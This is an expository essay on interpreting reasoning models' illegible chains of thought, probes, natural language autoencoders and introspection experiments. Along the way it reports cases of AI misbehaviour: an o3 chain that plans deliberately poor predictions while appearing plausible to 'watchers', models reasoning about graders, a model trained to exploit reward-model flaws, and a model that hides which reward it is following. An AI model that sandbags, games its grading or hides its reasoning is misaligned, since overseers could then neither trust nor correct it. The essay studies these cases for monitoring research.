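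Jose then asked whether unreadable reasoning works better than readable reasoning. QwQ answered each question 100 times, and for each question Jose correlated the legibility of the chain with whether the answer was right. Comparing chains across questions would make illegible ones look bad, because models write less legibly on harder questions. The average correlation was 0.061. The correlation was positive for some questions and negative for others, but with 100 answers per question, chance alone would often produce values of 0.1 in either direction. Even if the average reflects a real effect, a correlation of 0.061 accounts for less than half a percent of the variation in success.

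Jose takes the two results to mean that the illegible text helps QwQ somewhat, since the model does worse without it, but isn't a more powerful way of thinking than English. Jose's preferred explanation is "vestigial reasoning", in which the odd tokens help trigger the steps where reasoning happens but don't contain the reasoning themselves.

The first half of that conclusion depends entirely on the cut, and commenters on Jose's post found two problems with it. The first is that it removes everything after the first bad chunk, including any readable reasoning. One commenter imagined a chain that adds up four numbers, with "marinade" scattered between the steps. If we cut at the first "marinade", the model loses most of the sum and will probably get it wrong, even though the word contributed nothing. It would be fairer to remove only the meaningless words. Jose replied that this is difficult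 in practice, because the models he asked couldn't reliably pick out the useful words.

The other problem is that removing the reasoning puts the model in an unfamiliar situation. Caleb Biddulph, who introduced the term "vestigial reasoning", described a test on a model that judged loan applications. Its accuracy fell from 99.5% to 81.3% when it had to answer without its usual reasoning. Biddulph thinks this happened because the change confused the model, not because the model had been using the reasoning. For comparison, Jose mentions earlier work in which training on paraphrased reasoning reduced performance by 3–4%.

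Biddulph and another commenter both proposed settling the question by retraining QwQ on chains with the illegible tokens removed, or replaced with dots in case the model needs the same number of tokens. The other commenter was 90% confident that performance would drop by no more than 3%. Jose expected a larger drop for models whose chains are as illegible as OpenAI o3's, but hadn't run the experiment. Without it, Jose's first result shows only that QwQ needs something that comes after the cut.

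### Graders and hosts

The score used to decide where to cut is also open to question. *What counts as illegible reasoning?*, a post from April 2026, describes the difficulty of reproducing illegible reasoning in open models and the limits of using a language model as the judge. Its writer reported in a comment to Jose that different judges gave inconsistent scores, and that the judges might be reacting to features such as Chinese words that made sense in context. Jose has since acknowledged feedback that the judge gave inflated scores to some reasoning that was readable but hard to follow.

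Some of this comes from using one score to measure several properties. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) separates legibility, whether a person can read and follow the chain, from coverage, whether the chain contains all the reasoning that the answer required. Neither measures whether the model uses the chain. A model could depend on a chain that no person can follow, or make no use of a legible one, as with the swapped traces.

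In another test in the April post, QwQ received a whole chain instead of a cut one and answered the question several times. The test compared the accuracy of these answers with the model's average on that question. Chains that were more illegible led to more right answers, but the effect disappeared after controlling for length, so the longer chains probably helped for some reason other than their illegibility.

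A more serious problem affected the results for R1. Jose had run it through a service that passes requests on to companies hosting the model, and the requests went to a host called Targon. The researcher nostalgebraist, in *r1 cot illegibility revisited*, repeated the experiment with Jose's code and a different host, Novita:

| Host | Average illegibility | Chains scoring 7 or more | Right | Wrong |
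|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targon | 4.3 | 20.3% | 36.6% | 40.3% |
| Novita | 2.3 | 0% | 40.5% | 28.8% |

The gibberish almost vanished, and the answers improved. On the questions where Targon's chains had been worst, Targon's answers were wrong 78% of the time, while Novita's were wrong 48% of the time. The most likely explanation is that something was wrong with Targon's setup. If so, much of the unreadable R1 text that people tried to interpret was the result of a fault.

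nostalgebraist concludes that the gibberish wasn't helping R1, in the sense that legible reasoning would have done better. This doesn't tell us whether R1 would have done even worse if it had stopped when the gibberish began, and nostalgebraist suspects not but didn't test it. Jose accepted the criticism and agreed that the paper lacked good evidence for some of its claims. He still finds the cutting experiment interesting, and thinks, without much confidence, that QwQ is less sensitive to the choice of host.

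### What o3 meant by "watchers"

OpenAI's o3 is a better case to study because OpenAI could examine it at different stages of training. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, found that certain words appear far more often in o3's chains of thought than in ordinary text. Some of these words, most clearly "watchers", occur in sentences that nearly make sense. An excerpt quoted in *Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought* (1a3orn, 2025) contains a plan to make deliberately poor predictions but still "to appear plausible to watchers—they might run tests."

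We can infer from this sentence that watchers can judge o3's work and test it. They could be users, developers, people reading the chain of thought or an automatic grader. 1a3orn takes them to be people who might be reading the chain of thought, but this one sentence fits several of these candidates.

Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) had many more contexts in OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, a study of how often models reason about how someone is grading or monitoring them. To find unusual words, they compared each word's frequency in the chains with its frequency in web text. They then examined occurrences of the suspicious words in five test scenarios and recorded whether each referred to something inside the scenario's story, such as a customer who checks a report, or something outside it, such as a program that scores the model's answer.

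Early in o3's training, the word "watchers" was rare. As training went on, it became more common and more often referred to oversight outside the story. "Scoreboard" and "aggregator" changed in the same way. The researchers say that spotting such terms took extensive manual review, and that their meanings changed during training.

"Changed meaning" may be too strong for "watchers". Perhaps o3 used the word to mean "whoever is watching" throughout, and only the referent changed, much as "the president" keeps its meaning after an election. Some readers of 1a3orn's post thought the ordinary sense was enough to explain the word, and one thought it sounded religious. "Aggregator" is harder to explain this way, since its everyday sense has little to do with oversight.

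All of this evidence comes from context, so it shows only which words and situations the word appears with. To test whether o3 uses the word, a researcher could interrupt a chain of thought after "watchers", replace that word with another, and let the model continue. If "graders" barely changes the rest of the reasoning and the final action, while "customers" makes o3 less careful to appear plausible, that would support both the translation and the claim that the word matters. If substituting any noun gives the same result, the word isn't guiding the model at that point. This test measures what the model does next, whereas the translation method of Andreas and colleagues compared the beliefs that two messages would produce.

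Context can leave the question open, as it does with the word "Redwood". METR, which evaluates AI models, noticed that GPT-5 sometimes correctly identified that it was being tested but wrongly attributed the test to organisations such as Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Schoen and Nitishinskaya are less sure that this is a mistake, because the model seems to use "Redwood" for nearly anything to do with AI safety or evaluation, as people use "hoover" for any vacuum cleaner. The word appeared more often than "OpenAI" in o3's chains in the five scenarios.

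Other words that o3 often uses don't seem to refer to anything. "Disclaim", "overshadow", "illusions" and "marinade" appear in passages that repeat the same few words ten times or more. In one such passage, o3 wrote that it was going insane and would step back, then continued the task in something closer to English.

Word frequencies are evidence against the suspicion that o3 was hiding its thoughts. According to 1a3orn, "marinade" is 8,344 times as frequent in o3's reasoning about science questions as in ordinary text, and 6,943 times as frequent in its reasoning during alignment tests. If o3 used the word to hide its thoughts, it should have used it more in the alignment tests, where someone is more likely to be checking, but it used it slightly less there.

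### Drift, shorthand or empty repetition

1a3orn's post lists six possible causes of unreadable text and, for several of them, predicts the effect of removing it. If the model has developed a better language for its purposes, removing the text should hurt performance a lot. Another possibility is that repetition might give the model a break from an unproductive line of thought, as a walk does for a person. The odd words should then come in long blocks, and removing them should hurt performance somewhat.

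The unreadable passages might also be "spandrels", useless habits that training reinforced by accident. After a successful attempt, training makes everything in that attempt a little more likely, including a word that the model happened to repeat after a good idea. Removing a spandrel should harm the model's performance little or not at all. If the language has merely drifted, with no gain in efficiency, requiring the model to write normally should not harm its performance.

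During 2026, researchers who had read large numbers of these chains argued over which explanation fits best. Some expect word meanings to drift by default, because training that rewards only the final answer gives the model no reason to keep words in their usual senses. They think "watchers" and "aggregator" look like the result of this drift, and they compare the chains to notes that someone has hurriedly written for themselves. In their view, the endless "disclaim" arose separately, mostly in o3's later safety training, so showing that it is empty doesn't show that the rest of the text is.

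Reports from two developers give this side some support. In a comment on 1a3orn's post, Schoen quoted Meta's report on a coding model, which said that gibberish usually lowered the model's rewards and became rarer early in training, but could increase later if some attempts containing it happened to succeed. Jose quoted DeepSeek's report that rewarding R1 for keeping to one language made it slightly worse at its tasks. DeepSeek's result is weak evidence that unreadable text is useful, however, because anyone who knows both English and Chinese can read a chain of thought that mixes them.

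The other side thinks that most of the strange text is ordinary human shorthand. Reasoning models drop verbs and spaces as their chains of thought get longer. These abbreviations often save no tokens, although they look like the start of a compressed language. "Dog" may be a single token while "Dg" takes two, so a model that was compressing its thoughts would keep the full word. DeepSeek V3.2 also wrote a Chinese phrase with the wrong character, a homophone that people pick by mistake when typing phonetically. A model doesn't use a keyboard, so it presumably learned the error from people's hasty notes.

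These sceptics also regard o3 as an exception. Other companies' reasoning models, some more capable, write chains much closer to normal English. Defenders of the drift hypothesis reply that those companies may have trained their models, deliberately or not, to write readable chains, which would make the chains little evidence of what happens without such training. That is a fair point, but it makes the hypothesis hard to refute, because any readable chain can be attributed to training that outsiders don't know about. A company could settle much of this by training the same model twice, with and without pressure on the wording of its chains.

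The two sides are partly talking about different text. The changing use of "watchers" is good evidence of drift in at least one model, and the typing error is good evidence of imitation in another. Neither shows how much the model depends on the words, which researchers could test by removing them.

### Claude's card puzzle

Jose's six Claude models were the exception in 2025, because their chains stayed legible. By the following summer, Claude's reasoning was no longer always legible. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model with different safeguards, describes the model's reasoning as denser and harder to interpret than that of earlier models, often telegraphic and full of jargon, with rare passages that are almost completely illegible.

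The most extreme cases come from training. Anthropic used other Claude models to summarise several hundred thousand transcripts, and found illegible reasoning in a few kinds of task when the model worked for a long time. The model began to use invented jargon, odd punctuation and emojis, and typically returned to a more normal style just before using a tool or replying to a person. The problem was worst in a card puzzle near the end of training, where most long attempts started in plain language and gradually became incomprehensible.

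Anthropic printed part of one attempt. At first sight it is a wall of hyphens, arrows, card symbols and skulls, but some of it yields to the methods of the earlier sections. At one point the model lists cards in braces, followed by a number:

- {6♠}+2
- {6♠ 9♥}+1
- {6♠ 9♥ 4♣}, followed by "FULL"

The number of cards plus the number after the plus sign is always three. A natural guess is that the puzzle has three spaces, or "cells", for setting cards aside, and that the number after the plus sign is how many are still free. Elsewhere in the passage, a set of two cards has "+1", which fits. The model marks a set of four cards with "FOUR" and four skulls, as we would expect if there are only three spaces.

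So this text is much less alien than it looks. The notation seems to be private shorthand for a game that people play, and someone with the full record of the puzzle could check that guess against the position of the cards at each point. Unlike "disclaim disclaim", the symbols vary with the state of the plan.

But the notation could vary with the plan in this way even if it were only a by-product. A researcher could test this by changing "{6♠ 9♥}+1" to "{6♠ 9♥}+0" and letting the model continue. If it then looks for a way to free a space before setting another card aside, it is using the notation, and roughly as we interpret it. If it sets the third card aside anyway, either it doesn't use that number or it has recounted the cards from the list beside it. Telling these apart would require changing the list too, so that the list and the number match each other but not the game.

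## Internal states, probes and descriptions in words

A researcher who wants to know what a list of activations represents starts from the same position as with "vornek", because nobody can read the list. It may contain 4,000 numbers. The researcher can ask whether the numbers differ between photographs of bridges and harbours, which feature of the photographs they track, and what changes when someone alters the numbers. Repeated trials need a different design, because the only random step is when the model draws a token. Running one bridge photograph 25 times gives practically the same list each time, so the researcher needs to use different photographs of bridges.

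### What a probe's accuracy shows

A probe is a small statistical model that predicts a property of the input from the activations. The researcher might record the activations for 1,000 labelled photographs, train the probe on 800 of them and test it on the other 200. A linear probe, the usual kind, multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results:

p(bridge) = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of activations, w is the list of weights and b is a constant. The function σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)) turns the total into a probability, so a total of 0 gives 50% and a total of 2 gives 88%.

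With 4,000 weights to adjust, a linear probe can fit almost any labelling of 800 photographs, even a random one, so its accuracy on those 800 is not evidence that the activations carry information about bridges. If it also labels 95% of the held-out photographs correctly, the activations do carry that information, in a form that a simple formula can extract.

A more powerful probe, such as a neural network with several layers, may score higher because it computes the answer itself. Suppose a prompt contains 17 and 24, and the activations encode each separately. After training on thousands of examples, a strong probe could learn to multiply them and output 408, even if the model never did. Held-out examples wouldn't reveal this, because the probe would have learned multiplication in general. A linear probe can't multiply, but it can add, so keeping the probe simple reduces the problem without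 removing it.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe learns by itself. They gave each word in the vocabulary a fixed random label and trained the same kind of probe to predict those labels. The model's internal states shouldn't encode random labels, so a probe that predicts them well must have memorised which word has which label. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task. For example, a large probe that scores 97% on the real task and 92% on the control has a selectivity of 5 points. A linear probe that scores 94% and 70% has a selectivity of 24 points, so its slightly lower score on the real task is better evidence about the model. But the control detects only memorising, so a probe that had learned a computation such as multiplication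 could still have high selectivity.

Some current work uses probes with almost nothing to train. Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Quantitative Introspection in Language Models*, had Llama 3.2 3B, a small language model, answer more than twenty neutral questions, such as how photosynthesis works. It answered under instructions that made it happy in tone, and again under instructions that made it sad. They averaged the activations for each set of answers and took the difference:

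v = (h̄₊ − h̄₋) / ‖h̄₊ − h̄₋‖

The probe's score for any later text is h · v, which measures how far the activations h lie in the "happy" direction v. Martorell and Bianchi tested the probe on texts that the model had not written, compared it with random directions, and added v to the activations to see whether the model's output changed. The last check is necessary because high accuracy doesn't show that the model uses the direction. A probe that passes all three checks can still be mislabelled, and Martorell and Bianchi acknowledge that their directions may mix emotion with persona or style.

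### Natural language autoencoders

A probe tests only for what its designer thought to look for, so no list of probes will reveal that a model responds to something nobody has considered. Sparse autoencoders find candidate features without predefined targets, but someone still has to name them. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes Anthropic's attempt to produce open-ended descriptions of activations directly in English.

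A natural language autoencoder, or NLA, consists of two models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. Each round of training goes as follows:

1. The model under study reads some text, and the software records its activations h at one token. The layer is usually about two-thirds of the way through the model.
2. The verbalizer receives h in place of one token of its prompt and writes a description z of less than 500 tokens.
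3. The reconstructor reads z, without seeing h or the original text, and produces a new list of activations ĥ.
4. The software calculates the error, ‖h − ĥ‖², the squared distance between the two lists.

The software uses the error to train both models, but in different ways. The reconstructor's output is a list of numbers, so the software can calculate how to adjust each of its weights to bring ĥ closer to h. That calculation doesn't work for the verbalizer, because its output is a series of sampled words. The software instead trains the verbalizer with reinforcement learning, which makes it more likely to produce descriptions that lead to small errors.

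Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

The denominator is the error from always guessing the average activations h̄. If that error is 0.50 and the NLA's error is 0.15, the FVE is 0.7. Their NLAs reached FVEs between 0.6 and 0.8.

### Why a good reconstruction can come from a bad description

This objective doesn't require the description to be readable or true. Suppose the verbalizer wrote "harbour" wherever it should have written "bridge", and vice versa. If the reconstructor reversed the swap, the error would be the same. More generally, let π be any reversible way of recoding texts, including one that turns English into gibberish. A verbalizer that writes π(z) and a reconstructor that undoes π will do just as well as the original pair.

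This happened in some early runs, where the text became garbled while the FVE kept rising. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore gave both models a warm start. They cut off many passages at random points and asked Claude Opus 4.5 to describe what a language model would be "thinking about" at each one. The verbalizer learned to produce these descriptions from the activations, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activations from the descriptions, so both began the main training using words in roughly their English senses. A Kullback–Leibler penalty also discouraged the verbalizer from drifting too far.

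A drawback of the warm start is that Opus 4.5 saw the passages but not the activations, so its descriptions were guesses about what a model might be processing. The researchers admit that their instructions suggest answers to Opus and introduce unknown biases. The warm start alone gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, about half the final figure, and the verbalizer kept the layout of Opus's descriptions throughout later training.

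Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for hidden codes by shuffling the points in the descriptions, paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French before the reconstructor read them. If the information had been in the exact choice or order of words, the FVE should have fallen sharply, but it fell only slightly. Shortening a description to two or three sentences or removing contradictory claims lowered it much more, but both changes also remove ordinary information. The tests are evidence against codes that depend on wording. They are weaker evidence against codes that depend on content, such as naming a particular king to indicate a dynasty, because a French translation would still name the king.

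The descriptions do contain false details of this kind. One description of a text about Korean historical records included a mention of the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok* (*Annals of the Joseon Dynasty*), which was on the right subject but did not appear in the text. When the researchers deleted claims one at a time, deleting true claims damaged the reconstruction more on average than deleting false ones, but false claims on the right subject helped more than irrelevant ones. A false detail can therefore help the reconstruction, which would help explain why the rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training.

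Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend trusting broad themes over specific details and giving more weight to claims that recur at neighbouring tokens, which were more often true. But recurrence is weaker support than independent confirmation, because neighbouring activations share much of their information and the same verbalizer describes them all.

### Editing a description to change the model

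A description can also be tested by its effects. Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ends with "grab it", and it usually ended the second with "rabbit". At the line break between them, before the model had written any of the second line, the NLA's description already mentioned a rabbit several times. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "carrots" to "cheese" and "habit" to "house". They ran both versions through the reconstructor and subtracted one result from the other:

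Δ = ĥ(edited) − ĥ(original)

They then added a scaled copy of Δ to the model's activations at the line break. "Rabbit" disappeared from the completions, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The method worked about half the time, and some completions were odd, such as one about a mouse in the house of a cat.

This shows that the direction affects the rhyme, but Δ came from a text full of the word "mouse" and might only have made the model more likely to write it. A second experiment avoids this problem. The researchers asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but its system prompt (its background instructions) contained a formula that rewarded even numbers. The model nearly always gave an even number and didn't mention the reward. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's description and added the resulting direction at a single token of the system prompt.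 The model gave odd numbers much more often than when they added a random direction. The edit didn't name any number, so it seems to have changed how the model processed the rule. However, the original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through the public version of the model.

Descriptions are hardest to check when there is nothing in the text to compare them with. In a safety test, Opus 4.6 had an opportunity to blackmail an engineer and declined, and its reasoning didn't mention a test. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model took the scenario to be constructed. To find out whether such descriptions track anything, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled 50 tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript as "aware" if any of the 50 descriptions referred to an evaluation. Two of 50 ordinary coding transcripts counted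 as aware, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. The rate was above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never said that it suspected a test. The rate tended to fall when the researchers made the prompts more realistic. It also rose when they added a direction for "being tested" to the activations and fell when they subtracted it.

These results fit the hypothesis that the model represents itself as being tested. But realistic prompts also read less like tests, and the verbalizer might recover the style of the text from the activations and infer from it whether the prompt is a test. The added direction shows that the verbalizer can detect this content when it is inserted, but not that the content was there before. The researchers recommend using the rates only for comparisons, since a rate of 20% doesn't mean the model assigns a 20% probability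 to being tested.

### Verbalizers that restate the prompt

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) had already raised this problem for older verbalizers in *Do Natural Language Descriptions of Model Activations Convey Privileged Information?* They call information privileged if someone can get it only by looking inside the model. A verbalizer that merely recovers the prompt gives us no privileged information, because we already have the prompt.

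They took a standard test in which a model reads about, for example, the United States, and the verbalizer must use its activations to name the currency. They compared two verbalizers with the same language model given only the text of the prompt and the question:

| Method | Llama 3 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| LIT, trained to answer questions about a layer's activations | 64% | 61% |
| Patchscopes, which inserts one token's activations into a prompt | 38% | 27% |
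| Text only, no activations | 64% | 68% |

The text-only model has already learned that the United States uses the dollar, so it doesn't need the activations. The test can't show whether a verbalizer read an answer from the activations or had already learned it, so these scores don't show that the verbalizers failed to read anything. Li and colleagues also trained a model to reconstruct the prompt from the activations. When Llama answered the questions from the reconstructed prompts, it also averaged 64%.

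To create a test that requires privileged information, Li and colleagues trained the model under study on biographies of invented people. In one version, each person's country and tastes fitted their name, and LIT named the correct country 72% of the time. In another version, they shuffled the facts between people, and LIT's score fell to 3%. Its answers agreed better with the original facts than with the shuffled ones the model had learned, so it seems to have been guessing from names. In a third version, the facts were invented words, and both verbalizers scored zero on every question.

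The activations contained some information about the invented facts. In a follow-up with 200 people and up to ten possible answers per question, a linear probe was right 25% of the time, against 10% for guessing. It was tested on people absent from its training data, so it could not have memorised their facts. The verbalizers again scored zero, even though Li and colleagues had trained one of them on biographies of the same kind. However, the comparison favours the probe, because it chose from a short list while the verbalizers had to write an unusual word within 20 tokens. Giving the verbalizers the same list would show how much of the gap is due to this difference in format.

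The newer NLAs learn by reconstructing activations instead of answering questions, so these scores don't apply to them directly. But they face a similar ambiguity, as one of Anthropic's successes shows. Researchers had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit supposed flaws in the system that scores its answers, partly by training it on documents about a fictional Oxford study of those flaws. An AI agent investigating the model with an NLA could discover this motive without seeing the documents, which were also absent from the NLA's training. The NLA's descriptions sometimes even named the study. But the verbalizer had started as a copy of the same model, so its weights already contained knowledge of the documents. An auditor learns of the motive either way, but the overlap matters to someone who ascribes the content "known flaw in the scoring system" to one activation pattern, because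 that content might have come from the verbalizer's weights.

### Reasoning about maths problems

In 2026, another group of researchers tested whether NLAs can reveal a model's silent reasoning. They gave about 900 school competition problems to three openly available models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families and required an immediate answer, so any working had to happen in the activations. They then read the NLA's description of the last token before the answer.

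Few descriptions contained a coherent chain of reasoning, though some looked impressive. When Gemma was asked for the slope of the line through (6, 9) and (−1, −5), it correctly answered 2, and the description mentioned the slope formula, the value 14/7 and the answer. But of Gemma's 763 wrong answers, only two came with a description that clearly indicated the mistake.

One of the two concerned the smallest n for which 2ⁿ + 1 and 2ⁿ − 1 are both composite (not prime). The answer is 6, which gives 65 and 63. Gemma answered 561. According to the description, it was looking for the smallest "pseudoprime", a composite number that passes a test for primes. This explanation fits, because 561 is the smallest of a well-known kind of pseudoprime. When the researchers corrected the description and steered Gemma with the difference, as in the rabbit experiment, Gemma gave the right answer.

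A wider test weakens this otherwise strong evidence that the description had identified the cause of the error. The researchers tried the same thing on 65 promising problems and corrected 11, but directions taken from a different, randomly chosen problem corrected 10. For many of these problems, almost any disturbance seems to have been enough to change the wrong answer. Claude Opus 4.7 could also guess the pseudoprime mistake from the problem and the answer alone, so a verbalizer that had recovered both could have made up its description of the mistake.

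The reconstructions were too poor to settle the question. Of 39 easier problems that Qwen solved, only 10 had a reconstruction closer to the real activations than a fixed average was. Correcting a constant offset improved the reconstructions a lot, but they still barely distinguished versions of a problem that differed in a single number. An NLA that loses the numbers can't be tracking the steps of a calculation. Gemma's and Llama's NLAs did much better than Qwen's, and the researchers did not have access to Anthropic's, so the results may reflect the quality of these particular NLAs more than the method.

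### Planting a concept and asking the model about it

In these tests, nobody knows for certain what the activations represent. Experimenters can avoid this problem by inserting a known pattern into the activations. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), researchers at Anthropic did this and then asked the model to report what it detected, so the model served as its own verbalizer.

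To get a pattern for "bread", the researchers recorded the model's activations when it received the request "Tell me about bread", then subtracted the average activations for the same request with other words in place of "bread". They told the model that someone might inject a thought into its activations, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. In some trials, but not in the controls, they added the pattern to its activations while it read the question and replied.

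In 100 control trials, the ordinary Claude models never claimed to detect a thought. With a pattern present, Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models, detected and correctly named the concept about 20% of the time at the most effective of the many layers and strengths the researchers tried. With no false alarms in 100 trials, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3%. Even then, a correct report when a pattern is present would be six or seven times as likely as a false alarm when none is. A denial is almost no evidence that a pattern is absent, since the model also missed most of the patterns.

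To test whether the patterns just made the model more likely to say yes, the researchers asked unrelated questions to which it normally answers no. The patterns didn't make it answer yes more often. The model might also have reported a thought because doing so let it talk about bread, but in a version where it could talk about any concept after answering no, it still detected 18% of the patterns. Random patterns had to be much stronger to have any effect, and even then the model reported a thought in only 9 of 100 trials. The words it gave for them, such as "mirror" or "Pennsylvania", seemed arbitrary, so it may have detected that something was there and made up the content.

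The rate of false alarms varied between models. Some versions that Anthropic had trained to avoid refusals, with less emphasis on honesty, often claimed to detect thoughts when there were none, and one of them most often named apples and elephants. Models with only the initial training on text also had many false alarms and did no better than chance overall. Success rates are therefore hard to interpret without control trials on the same version of a model.

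The wording of the question mattered too. When the researchers asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, it said yes in 20% of trials without a pattern and 42% of trials with one. But it showed signs of having identified the pattern in only 2 of 50 replies.

In another experiment, researchers forced the model to reply "bread" to an unrelated sentence, then asked whether it had meant to say that. It usually apologised and said the word was an accident. When they added the activation pattern for "bread" before the forced reply, the model more often claimed that the word was intentional, and it could invent a reason for choosing it. Adding the pattern after the reply had no similar effect. The later answer therefore seems to depend on the earlier activations, which is good evidence that the model uses them. The experiment gives little support to the model's explanations,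 though, because the reasons it gave were false.

The same caution applies to successful reports of planted thoughts. When Opus 4.1 described a planted thought as "overly intense", the experiment could confirm only that the model had detected a pattern and named the concept.

### Ratings from 0 to 9

A model might be able to report planted patterns, which are unusual, without being able to report the states it gets into by itself. Martorell and Bianchi tested this with their four probes for Llama 3.2 3B, named wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity. Llama held 40 ten-turn conversations with another model that played the user. After each turn, the researchers asked Llama, in a separate copy of the conversation, to rate, for example, how happy it was from 0 to 9. They compared this rating with the probe's score for the reply Llama had written just before the question.

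The printed ratings were nearly useless because the model kept repeating the same few numbers. Martorell and Bianchi therefore calculated the average of all ten digits, weighted by the probability that the model gave to each:

E = 0 × P(0) + 1 × P(1) + … + 9 × P(9)

The model might give 7 a probability of 0.6 and 8 a probability of 0.4. If the software picks the most probable digit, the output is 7, but E, the probability-weighted average, is 7.4. If the probabilities later change to 0.55 and 0.45, the printed digit stays the same and E rises to 7.45.

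E tended to rise and fall with the probe scores. Their rank correlation, which is 1 when two measures put everything in the same order, was 0.76 for interest, 0.68 for wellbeing, 0.51 for impulsivity and 0.40 for focus. When random directions replaced the probes, the correlation ranged from −0.11 to 0.17. A cheerful conversation could raise both the rating and the score even if the two were unconnected, so the researchers also added each probe's direction to the activations while keeping the conversation the same. The ratings changed as expected for all four.

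This shows that the ratings depend on something that the probes measure. Whether the ratings count as reports about an internal state is less clear. The "happy" direction came from getting the model to write in a happy voice, and a writer using that voice would give a higher number when asked how happy they are. The model could therefore produce the right rating by continuing in that voice, without detecting anything about itself. In its injection experiments, Anthropic guarded against a similar problem by requiring the model to say that it detected a thought before naming the thought.

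A larger model, Llama 3.1 8B, had correlations of 0.93 for wellbeing and 0.96 for interest, but only 0.07 for impulsivity and −0.23 for focus. Steering it towards one end of the impulsivity scale moved its ratings towards the other end. Martorell and Bianchi suspected a bad probe, but said the model might also be unable to report this state reliably. They excluded this case, and a similar one in a smaller model, from their average for each model size. These were two of the clearest failures, so excluding them makes the ratings look more dependable than they were. When a probe and a rating disagree, at least one of them is wrong. A third measure, such as the effect on some other behaviour, would help to tell which.

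### "Lack" as a word for short answers

A word that passes a causal test may still mean something different to a person than to a model. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) added a new word to the vocabulary of Gemma 3 4B, a small language model from Google. The model represents each word as a list of numbers called an embedding. The researchers adjusted only the new word's embedding, until asking Gemma for an answer described by that word made it reply in a single sentence.

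Hewitt and colleagues then asked Gemma for synonyms of the new word. Its list included "absence", "no" and, more strangely, "lack". They tested "lack" by substituting it for the new word. When they added "Give me a lack answer" to ordinary questions, the average length of Gemma's replies fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut the median length of replies from Gemini 2.5 Flash, a different Google model that had never encountered the new word, from 37 sentences to 4. They call such words machine-only synonyms, because models treat them alike although people see no connection.

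They repeated the test with words trained for other kinds of answer. The scores below show how much of the difference between Gemma's normal replies and the training examples each synonym produced:

| New word trained for | Gemma's synonym | Share of the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Single sentences | statement | 86% |
| Single sentences | record | 0% |
| Long answers | lengthy | 13% |
| Long answers | detailed | −6% |
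| Flattery | unrivaled | 25% |
| Wrong answers | tiny | 24% |

By the same measure, "lack" scores about 65%. "Record" scores zero, so not every odd word shortens Gemma's answers. A person would expect "detailed" to be a synonym for a word that produces long answers, but asking for a detailed answer made Gemma's replies slightly shorter. Someone judging these synonyms by how sensible they look would have kept "detailed" and rejected "lack".

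Each new embedding started as a copy of an ordinary word's embedding, so some of the odd synonyms may simply reflect what was left of that word rather than what training added. The starting word for both flattery and wrong answers was "single", and Gemma's synonyms for the flattery word included "unique" and "uncommon", which are close to "single" in meaning. "Lack" is harder to explain this way, because the embedding for single sentences started from "accurate".

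The same thing could happen in an NLA's descriptions. The reconstructor is a copy of the model under study, so if that model treats "lack" as a word for brevity, a description containing "lack" could produce an accurate reconstruction and still mislead human readers. Having another language model paraphrase the description might not expose this, since Gemini responded to "lack" much as Gemma did. Asking people to predict the model's behaviour from the description would be a better test, because a reader who took "lack" in its English sense would have little reason to expect a short answer.

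## Whether an output or state can misrepresent

Suppose that "vornek" depends on the photograph, that contrast inputs tie it to bridges, and that replacing it with "salit" sends out the boat instead of the road crew. Smoke could pass similar tests, because it depends on fire and makes people leave buildings. But smoke can't misrepresent a fire, whereas a map can misrepresent a town by showing a street that nobody built. If "vornek" has content in the way a map does, the model must be able to print it wrongly.

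*Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) connects this difference with function. A warm rock and a thermometer both carry information about temperature, but only the thermometer has the function of showing it. So a thermometer that shows 15 degrees in a room at 20 degrees misrepresents the temperature, but a cold rock in the same room does not.

Not everyone who talks about representation requires that a representation can be wrong. *Commentary on Favela and Machery* discusses a survey in which neuroscientists and psychologists agreed more readily that brain activity "is about" a stimulus than that it "represents" one. The commentary argues that if scientists don't care about content that can be wrong, they should stop talking about representation. Interpretability researchers could do the same.

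### The disjunction problem

Suppose the researcher reserves the word "bridge" for structures over water and calls those over dry valleys "viaducts". The model replies to 100 photographs of each, and to 100 of harbours:

| Photographs | "Vornek" | "Salit" |
|---|---|---|
| Bridges | 95 | 5 |
| Viaducts | 60 | 40 |
| Harbours | 5 | 95 |

If "vornek" means "bridge", the model was wrong about 60 viaducts. If it means "bridge or viaduct", the model was right about those 60 and wrong about the other 40. More trials would make the percentages more precise but wouldn't show which replies count as mistakes. This is the disjunction problem, which the philosopher Jerry Fodor raised in *Psychosemantics* (1987) against theories on which a state represents whatever causes it. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) treats it as a problem any theory of representation must solve.

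If we always chose the content that implies the fewest mistakes, the model could never be wrong. "Bridge" implies 70 mistakes here and "bridge or viaduct" implies 50, but "whatever makes the model print 'vornek'" always implies none.

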